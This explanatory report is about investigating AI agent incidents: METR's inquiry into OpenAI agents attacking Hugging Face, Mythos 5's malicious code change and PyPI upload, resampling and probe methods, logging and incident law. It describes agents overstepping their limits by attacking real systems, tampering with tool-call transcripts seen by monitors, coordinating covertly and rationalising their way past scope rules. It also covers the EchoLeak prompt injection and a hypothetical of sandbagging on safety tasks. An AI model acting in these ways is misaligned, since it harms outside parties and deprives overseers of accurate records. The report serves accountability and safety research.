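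The agents' written admissions that they were breaking the rules are fairly strong evidence, since an agent had nothing obvious to gain by writing them. The agents may also have written freely because they didn't expect the scorer to see their reasoning. One asked itself whether its thoughts were logged at all. The analysts found very little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to automated checks, but this is weaker evidence, because an agent could have left such thoughts unwritten and the analyst was a model that had shown some sympathy for its subjects. METR based its finding that agents knew they were out of scope on searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough to say that they often knew but not to give a percentage.

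An agent's knowledge is also different from a company's. Schneier on Security asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a reader replies that intent would be hard to prove. The chain of thought shows what the agents understood, but the notes and messages of the staff who handled the alerts of 27 June and 5 July would be better evidence of what people at OpenAI understood.

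### The altered tool-call records

Many of the agents expressed interest in altering their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. At least 20% did so clearly, or around 50% by looser criteria. Some succeeded, and in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), METR found tool calls whose recorded command or output did not match what had happened on the machine.

All the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, such as a harmless command that appeared to return a word it could not have produced. METR found no case in which an agent used the method to hide part of the attack. The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96, because the search missed several cases that the investigators knew about, and a careful alteration would be harder to spot than a test. METR argues against a large hidden problem because preparing an alteration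 took steps that were visible in the transcript, and if agents had moved on to ambitious concealment, there should have been some half-successful attempts.

The investigators nearly missed the alterations. Their first search for deception, during the early visits, found none of them. They found the alterations only on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied the larger set of transcripts and the investigators had added a search for this particular behaviour.

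METR says that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts it was given. OpenAI's report, published the same day, seems to contradict this. OpenAI says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two statements could both be true if they refer to different records. OpenAI may keep another log for its graders and monitors, written by a part of the system that the agents couldn't reach. METR's report lends this some support. It describes agents editing log files on their own machines without affecting the transcripts, so OpenAI evidently protected some records better than others.

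OpenAI and METR may also mean different things by affecting a log. If an agent's program changed a result before the scaffold recorded it, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment with the failed software test, OpenAI could say that the log was unaffected while METR says that the output was altered. A monitor reading the log would receive the false result either way.

A third possibility is that the statements cover different runs. OpenAI's sentence appears in a discussion of cheating in training and evaluation generally, and covers only attempts the company observed. METR was writing about particular transcripts from July. The question barely applies to the ExploitGym scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts.

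Neither report establishes whether OpenAI's monitors read the true commands or the false ones. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could resolve the question by matching the 96 transcripts to the entries its monitors read and publishing which commands those entries show. Until then, an investigator should treat a tool result in these transcripts as output from a machine that the agent may have controlled. The records at Hugging Face are less vulnerable to this problem because they include logs from servers that the agents would have had to compromise separately.

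OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control of the system that stored it, so the copy may not be fully reliable either. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw no attempt succeed, and it considers serious alteration unlikely. However, it had no transcripts from 19 July to check against.

### How independent was the inquiry?

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI apart from the API credits, and they published findings unfavorable to the company. But they worked at its offices, on data it selected, under an agreement that let it remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many passages in the report are paraphrases. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

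The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material dates from 7 July or later. Fortune gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the agents' use of message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the company's handling of the incident.

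METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

The inquiry seems independent enough to provide valuable evidence of how the agents behaved, because the investigators chose their own searches, challenged the first selection of transcripts and got a much better one. But it can't serve as an independent check on OpenAI's conduct, because the only detailed account of why staff let the June run continue, and why nobody recognised the importance of the message board, comes from OpenAI.

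AISI has also had an incident, during cyber testing that it ran itself, and it published a report on the agents' unsanctioned behaviour. METR cites that report when it notes that agents built on other companies' models have also improvised message boards. This makes it less likely that the boards were peculiar to one research model.

### Searching earlier runs for the cause

OpenAI also searched further back than the inquiry could, using AI to examine the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. The first signs it found dated from months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't access, and it left a file in Artifactory while trying to reach them. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. An internal team noticed some of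 this activity around 26 May.

The search also suggested that the habit came from training. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that some of them extended this to channels of their own. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common. Some of these attempts had helped an agent complete its task, and training had rewarded them.

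These findings are plausible and fit what the agents did in July. But they come from a company examining its own training, using searches it improved after it knew what to look for. A behaviour that increased before the attack may have contributed to it, but so may the impossible tasks, the long running times, the missing safeguards and the messages from other agents.

OpenAI has tested one of these factors. It built an evaluation of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Testing the other factors on the model that led the attack would require running it again. METR could not query that model, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted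 it after the incident.

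## Testing an explanation of what an agent did

OpenAI deactivated the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody could rerun it to find out why it behaved as it did. Investigators could still run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was involved in two other incidents that came to light that summer. Both happened during hacking exercises meant to involve only practice targets. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. In the other incident, during one of Anthropic's own evaluations, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

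In both transcripts, the model's reasoning described the targets as simulated. Anthropic accepted this in July, saying that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic changed its mind because of a set of experiments, and the ticket company could use similar ones to test its own explanation of the deletion.

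### Finding the decisive step

The PyPI transcript contains 1,881 actions, so an investigator first has to decide which to test. The most useful one to test is the decisive step, where a different action would have changed the outcome.

Automated methods have been poor at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents share a task, and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best of three automated methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than guessing. Models have improved a great deal since May 2025, so current methods may do better.

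Even a perfect reader would have some difficulty identifying the decisive step. If an agent makes a mistake early on and then passes up five chances to correct it, any of the six steps could count as decisive. And since agents are non-deterministic, a different action at one step usually changes only the probability of the outcome. Resampling from successive points can measure that change. In the earlier example, deletions followed in 20 of 100 continuations after the rejected password, and in 90 of 100 after the agent wrote "probably for the same server", so the decisive step lies somewhere between those two points. An automated reader can suggest where to restart, and rerunning the agent from there can test the suggestion.

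Questioning a model at different points in a transcript can also help locate when its answers changed. Anthropic paused the PyPI transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. At about action 70, soon after it had committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400. An investigator who read only the reasoning around the upload would have missed the period when the model still acknowledged the risk.

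### Checking an automated reader

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to validate a scanner, the paper's term for any program or model that searches logs for a pattern. People label a sample of the transcripts, and the researchers compare these labels with the scanner's. The sample should include every category the scanner can assign, both successful and failed runs, and cases where the scanner's label was uncertain. Ideally, the people labelling don't know the scanner's labels or what result the researchers expect. Subjective questions need several labellers. If the researchers switch the scanner to a different model, they have to validate it again.

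The sample also needs transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Suppose a scanner searches 10,000 transcripts for agents using passwords they found, and flags 200, 180 of them correctly. Reviewers then read 300 of the other 9,800 and find no missed cases. By the rule of $3/n$, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still be misses, which would be 98 cases. The scanner might have found only 180 of 278 cases, or 65%, even though 90% of its flags were right.

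Dubois and colleagues built a scanner to detect refusals. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.998. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and only one researcher labelled the data. The team also reused the same validation set after refining the scanner's instructions, which tends to make results look better. They say nobody yet knows how large a validation set should be or how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts get longer.

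A scanner may also accept a false account because the agent's reasoning repeats it. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the incidents, they missed the PyPI case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Dubois and colleagues recommend making a scanner cite the passages that support its verdict. This prevents the scanner from inventing evidence, but in this case the model had written the passages and they were wrong. A scanner that also had the network logs could have checked whether the traffic was reaching real servers.

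### Rerunning with one thing changed

The ticket company suspects the engineer's vague instruction to "drop any tables we no longer use". To test this, it writes a second version that names two tables to drop, and runs the agent 60 times with each version. It restores both databases before every run and keeps the model, settings and passwords the same. The agent deletes `sales_archive` in 18 runs with the vague wording (30%) and 3 with the clear wording (5%).

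The difference is 25 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance if the company repeated the whole experiment, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{60} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{60}} \approx 0.066$$

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 38 points. The wording almost certainly matters, but the company can't say precisely how much.

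Every run in this experiment starts from the engineer's message, so the wording can influence every step. If the company instead kept the recorded steps and changed the wording just before the deletion, it would miss any influence the wording had on those steps.

The company can count deletions by checking the database, but many experiments need a model to grade the outcomes. Anthropic is most confident in results that compare grades between conditions, since these depend less on how strict the grader is. If a grader missed a fifth of the deletions in both sets of runs, the measured rates would be 24% and 4%. The difference would shrink to 20 points, but the first rate would still be six times the second.

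Editing a transcript can itself affect behaviour. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the run from about that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, the model stopped every time. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of reruns, so the statement's effect should be measured against 14% rather than 5.5%. The ticket company could include a similar control by running a third version that rephrases the vague instruction without making it clearer.

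### Was the wording necessary?

The experiment shows that vague wording makes deletions more common, but the company also wants to know whether it caused the original deletion. *Probabilities of Causation* (Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, 2000) shows how much an experiment can reveal about this, using a quantity called the probability of necessity. Here, that is the probability that the agent would not have deleted the table if the wording had been clear, given that it did delete it when the wording was vague.

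Suppose the company could know what would have happened in each run under both wordings. There would be four groups of runs:

| With the vague wording | With the clear wording | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Deletion | $a$ |
| Deletion | No deletion | $b$ |
| No deletion | Deletion | $c$ |
| No deletion | No deletion | $d$ |

The probability of necessity is $b/(a+b)$, the share of deletions under the vague wording that the clear wording would have prevented. The experiment can't measure $a$ or $b$ separately, because each run uses only one wording. But it does give $a+b = 0.30$ and $a+c = 0.05$. Since $c$ can't be negative, $a$ is at most 0.05 and $b$ is at least 0.25, so

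$$\text{probability of necessity} \geq \frac{0.30 - 0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.83$$

At most about 3 of the 18 deletions would also have happened with the clear wording. The true value could be between 0.83 and 1, and it is exactly 0.83 if the clear wording never leads to a deletion that the vague wording would have avoided. Bürger and colleagues calculated their minimum for the influence of a patient's sex in the same way.

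The bound relies on several assumptions:

- Nothing except the wording differs systematically between the two sets of runs.
- The runs don't affect one another.
- The reruns reproduce the original conditions, including the model version, and the original run was a typical example of them.
- The measured rates are close to the true ones. With only 60 runs per wording, a 95% interval for the bound itself runs from about 0.46 to 0.95.

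The table also assumes that each run has a definite outcome under the wording it didn't receive, which is an idealisation for a non-deterministic agent.

Even a bound of 0.83 falls well short of explaining why the original run went as it did, because it describes an average over runs that may have reached the deletion in different ways. Suppose the provider helped the company restart the run from the sentence "probably for the same server", and the agent deleted the table in 54 of 60 runs with each wording. The wording would then have had no measurable effect after that sentence, but it might have made the agent more likely to write the sentence.

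Several causes can also be necessary at once. If the agent never deletes the table when the production password is missing from the deploy folder, the password's probability of necessity is 1. It makes no sense to add this to the 0.83 for the vague instruction or to divide the blame in that proportion. The vague instruction was far from sufficient, because 42 of the 60 runs that used it ended without a deletion.

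### Testing what the model said it believed

If Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook its targets for simulations, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues took a compacted summary of AISI's transcript from just before the malicious code change and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A program without internet access simulated the results of the tool calls.

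When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not, with about four clarifications, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is above about 89% with 95% confidence. These counts include runs in which it only prepared a further attack. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

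Anthropic found a similar pattern in the PyPI case. Stronger evidence that the internet was real, added just before the model committed to its plan, changed what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic instead added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

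Believing that the targets were simulated is therefore not enough to explain the attacks. Both organisations think the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that Mythos 5 and other models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many real developers have such files. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in its reasoning.

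Momentum may also have contributed. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope immediately before its next action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Finding the right instruction in a prompt therefore doesn't show that it still had much effect.

These experiments don't fully reproduce the incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced misleading words in AISI's summary, such as "persona" and "sim", before every experiment, so they couldn't measure how much those words had contributed. Both sets of reruns also began partway through a transcript that already contained misconduct, so the model may just have been continuing it. The results also depend on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said the attack would harm real people. When the models were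 asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between their answers and their actions was clear in just three.

### Comparing matched tasks

Some causes are almost impossible to detect from a single run. If an agent fails at a difficult programming task, the transcript may look the same whether the agent lacked the ability or wasn't really trying. Researchers can test for the difference by giving the agent many pairs of tasks that match in everything except the suspected cause.

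Suppose a developer suspects that its model does worse work when a task is part of safety research. The developer writes two versions of each coding task, one presented as safety research and the other as ordinary product work. The model completes 30% of the safety versions and 40% of the others. By the same reasoning as in the database example, the safety framing causes the model to fail at least 10 of every 40 tasks it would otherwise complete. If an earlier model completed both versions at the same rate, it would be less likely that the safety versions were simply harder.

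With enough tasks, such a comparison would be good evidence that the framing matters, but it wouldn't show which part of the framing the model responds to. If the model also wrote about ethical doubts in the safety versions, the developer couldn't tell whether the doubts caused the poor work or only accompanied it.

To test whether the attack in AISI's incident was peculiar to that run, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less.

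The low rates are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models were much more likely to recognise that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and they may have behaved better only for that reason. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, so it might deliver it where an attack was easier. Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently with real ones.

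### Looking inside the model

Rerunning a model shows what changes its behaviour, but not what it was computing when it originally acted. OpenAI says its results with Astra show that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. White-box methods are the main candidates.

A linear probe is one of the simplest. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

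$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. To train a probe for the ticket company's case, researchers would collect some texts in which an agent is connected to a production server and others in which it is connected to a test server. They would record the model's activations on both and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probe's output distinguished the two cases. Suppose there are only two activations, 2.0 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives an 82% probability that the server is a production server. If the probe gave a result like this just as the agent wrote "probably for the same server", the company would have some reason to doubt that the deletion was an honest mistake.

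Probes have worked well in some tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. The researchers still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence.

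A probe can detect something that merely accompanies its target. The ticket company's probe might respond to the word "deploy", which appears more often near production servers. Li and colleagues' probes had a related problem, since classifiers given only the text did about as well. Even a correct reading shows only that the information was present in the model. To test whether the model used it, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes.

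Anthropic used two other white-box tools in its investigation. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of explanation, which can include things that aren't in the activations. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. In the PyPI transcript, the agent explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's explanations indicated that the environment was real. The template lens linked activations to words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic considers these results only weakly suggestive.

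Some of the explanations also described the models as rationalising. When asked what it would do if it knew its target was real, the internal research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed, but in 210 of these it continued with its task. Anthropic found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. On this question, however, the model said it would not proceed and then stopped in only 15 answers. At a rate of 10 in 210, fewer than one of those 15 would be expected to show the sign, so its absence is weak evidence of a difference unless Anthropic examined many more answers in which the model stopped. The explanations may also have only described the text, since a model that argues its target is simulated is already writing a justification.

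These tools need the model's weights, so the ticket company would depend on its provider. The provider could feed the recorded text back through the same model and recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences. It would need the exact text, including the raw reasoning. Storing the activations during every run would avoid the recomputation but take up a lot of space. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, at two bytes each, would produce 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a run of a million tokens.

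Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than resampling or white-box results, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. This ranking is reasonable for most purposes, but Anthropic's July explanation came from the chain of thought, and resampling provided some of the clearest evidence against that explanation.

### What a full inquiry would ask

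In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

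The proposal covers the character of the misbehaviour and its origins. To understand its character, investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether copies of the model colluded. They would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not answer that last question from any record of the incident, so they would need to run the model in similar situations.

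To investigate where the behaviour came from, METR would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It wants investigators to have complete transcripts or environments, to interview staff, and to be able to search training data for similar incidents. The most thorough inquiries would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and measure how the resulting model differs. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

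Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The Hugging Face inquiry was much narrower, and METR (2026) had six days at OpenAI for it.

Existing explanations are weakest on the role of training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic did, and found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning. The rate did not rise during training, which is evidence against the training having directly rewarded it. Anthropic found no single root cause, but adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. A developer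 may therefore be able to reduce a behaviour without knowing what caused it.

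## Keeping records that can hold someone to account

An explanation of the deletion would help the ticket company prevent another one, but it wouldn't be enough to hold someone responsible. Suppose the agent had deleted the concert venue's table instead, and the venue wanted compensation. The venue would have to identify who was behind the agent and show what duty that person or company had and that a breach of it led to the table's loss. It would also need evidence that a court could check without having to trust the other side.

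The venue could fail at any of these points, because other people hold most of the records. Its own log contains an account name and a network address, which don't identify anyone. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article on liability for agents, adds that agents can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances based on more than one model. The venue can avoid part of this problem by suing the company that ran the agent. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a guide for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal declined to treat the airline's chatbot as a legal entity separate from the airline.

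Most evidence of a duty is in documents the venue has never seen, such as the provider's terms, the ticket company's password policy and the engineer's approval settings. Each party can also argue that someone else failed in a duty. The engineer can blame the colleague who left the password in a readable file, the company can blame the model for not asking, and the provider can blame the customer for letting shell commands run without approval.

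The venue needs the transcript to connect the deletion to the vague instruction, and the ticket company holds that transcript. The provider could confirm it from its own copy, if the contract allowed the provider to keep one and 30 days haven't passed. An experiment could strengthen the evidence for the link, though the minimum of 0.83 in the earlier example is an average over many runs.

Even an unaltered log contains only what its designers chose to record, long before any dispute. ComplexDiscovery gives the example of a company that records who approved an action but not how long that person looked at it, so nobody can later prove that the approval was careless.

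### Matching causes to records

Ezell and colleagues designed a framework to help investigators identify the records they need. It sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffold. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available in that case. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

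Applied to the ticket company's deletion, the framework gives a list of suspects and shows who holds the evidence about each.

| Factor | Possible cause | Record that could test it | Main holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: training | Training rewarded finishing a task despite obstacles | Training documentation and change logs | Model developer |
| System: scaffold | The scaffold had no check on passwords found in other folders | Scaffold code and component logs | Maker of the scaffold |
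| Context: task | "Any tables we no longer use" was vague | The engineer's prompt | Ticket company and provider |
| Context: tools | The production password worked from a laptop | Access settings and the state of the database before and after | Operations team |
| Context: information | Nothing told the agent that the finance team read the table | The full input to the model | Ticket company and provider |
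| Cognitive: understanding | The agent took the production server for the test server | Chain of thought and tool calls | Provider, with a summary at the ticket company |
| Cognitive: decision | The agent used another password without asking | Chain of thought and tool calls | Provider, with a summary at the ticket company |

The table has no row for an action carried out incorrectly, because the database client did exactly what the agent requested. More than one row may apply. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of the damage, but Ezell and colleagues say they arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds a misunderstanding should also ask what produced it.

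Ezell and colleagues match the factors with three kinds of information. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffold. System documentation and access cover how the developer built the agent, what changed between versions, and the means to run it again. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before and after. The chain of thought can help with all three groups of factors, but tool information helps only with the contextual ones.

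They also separate what should go into an incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. A report would contain redacted logs, a description of the tools, and the version and settings needed for a rerun. The companies would keep the complete logs and the change records. For serious incidents, investigators might also get supervised access to the model.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the model reveal confidential data. Public advisories described the attack, and Microsoft fixed the problem, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. A remedy for one of these failures might not fix the other. Ezell and colleagues say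 the reasoning text, the intermediate prompts and the change logs would help to show which had happened.

The framework produces hypotheses and a list of records, but it does not assign blame. It also depends on developers understanding their own systems. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which had access to all the documentation. The company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

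### Delegation, autonomy and memory

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, published in September 2026, builds on this work with advice from 23 experts in universities and industry. It focuses on security incidents, in which an attacker compromises an agent, but its list of records would also help with accidents.

The paper recommends saving every token of the model's reasoning and the full input at each stage, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. Malicious text may be in an agent's input only briefly and leave no trace. Agents with a memory also need a record of everything they read from it and write to it. An attacker could plant a false note in an agent's memory in March that has no effect until October. A company that keeps logs for six months would by then have deleted the entry showing where the note came from.

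Records should also identify who started each task, who passed it on, and whose identity the agent used for each tool call. If the ticket company's agent had handed the clean-up to a second agent, the second agent's log might show a legitimate request from a trusted agent. Only a record of the full chain would show that the engineer had asked for work on the test database.

The paper distinguishes the autonomy an agent has by design from its effective autonomy during the incident. The ticket company's agent was able to ask for approval before every command, but the engineer had switched this off for shell commands, so no person reviewed the deletion. The company could still truthfully tell a court that the agent had this feature. A record of the setting at the time would prevent the company from relying on it as a safeguard.

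Logs also need to describe actions in terms people can interpret. An agent that operates a web browser may leave a record of a click at certain coordinates, but an investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve". The paper calls this difference the semantic gap. It considers how to close the gap, and how long before and after an incident companies should keep logs, to be unsolved research problems. Its recommendations are expert judgement, and nobody has yet tested whether investigators with all these records reach better conclusions.

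### The law in December 2026

No major law on AI incidents yet requires companies to keep an agent's chain of thought. The table summarises the main rules in the EU and California.

| Rule | Who must do what | Time limits | Chain of thought | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and keep the logs they control | At least six months | Not mentioned | Generally not covered before release |
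| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations using high-risk systems must keep the logs they control | At least six months | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | Not mentioned | Generally not covered before release |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents | 2 to 15 days to report; under the code, five years to keep the documentation | Not mentioned | Disputed |
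| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Not required | Covered, but only for a narrow set of incidents |

The logging duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are part of regulated products.

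Keeping logs for six months would have helped the ticket company. If the finance team discovers a deletion at the end of a 90-day quarter, and the deletion was equally likely to happen on any day, logs kept for 30 days would still include it in only a third of cases. Logs kept for six months would always include it. But an agent that tidies a ticket database would not normally count as high-risk, so the company would have no duty to keep the agent's logs even after 2027.

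The duties are also vague about what logs must contain. The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires logging that makes a system's operation traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose". *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually fill some of this gap. ComplexDiscovery reports that it reached its final ballot in August 2026.

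Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026, but there may be little to report under it until December 2027. It covers high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk.

When the duty does apply, the deadline runs from when the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider may send an incomplete report first and must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for non-deterministic agents because a quick fix could destroy the conditions an investigator needs for a rerun. But a provider with poor records may take longer to recognise a causal link, which would delay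 its deadline.

#### Reports about the most capable models

A separate duty in Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including the leading ones. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that this duty depends on a definition written for a different purpose. A "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers seem to take "property" here to mean physical objects. On that reading, neither the venue's lost table nor the intrusion at Hugging Face would qualify.

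The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance, both add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither binds the courts. The code also covers the investigation. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft that calls for a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company could hardly explain an agent's behaviour in such an analysis without using the chain of thought, but that does not oblige it to preserve the text or hand it over.

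OpenAI, which has signed the code, reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the Commission's AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public source of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies that report some protection.

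#### California

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models. Developers must say in each incident report whether the incident involved internal use, and the largest must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. LawAI notes that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other catastrophic harm counts only at the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. An agent that escapes its test environment and hacks another company will therefore often fall outside this definition.

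For incidents that qualify, the developer sends the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report incidents but don't say what investigation should follow or what evidence to keep. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

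California may tighten its rules. An executive order calls for state agencies to recommend a broader definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. LawAI proposes making events such as an autonomous cyberattack reportable even if no one is hurt, giving the state power to compel records and testimony, and requiring developers to preserve evidence for five years. Relying on observable events is particularly sensible because it is much easier for a developer to check whether its model got past a control than to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased.

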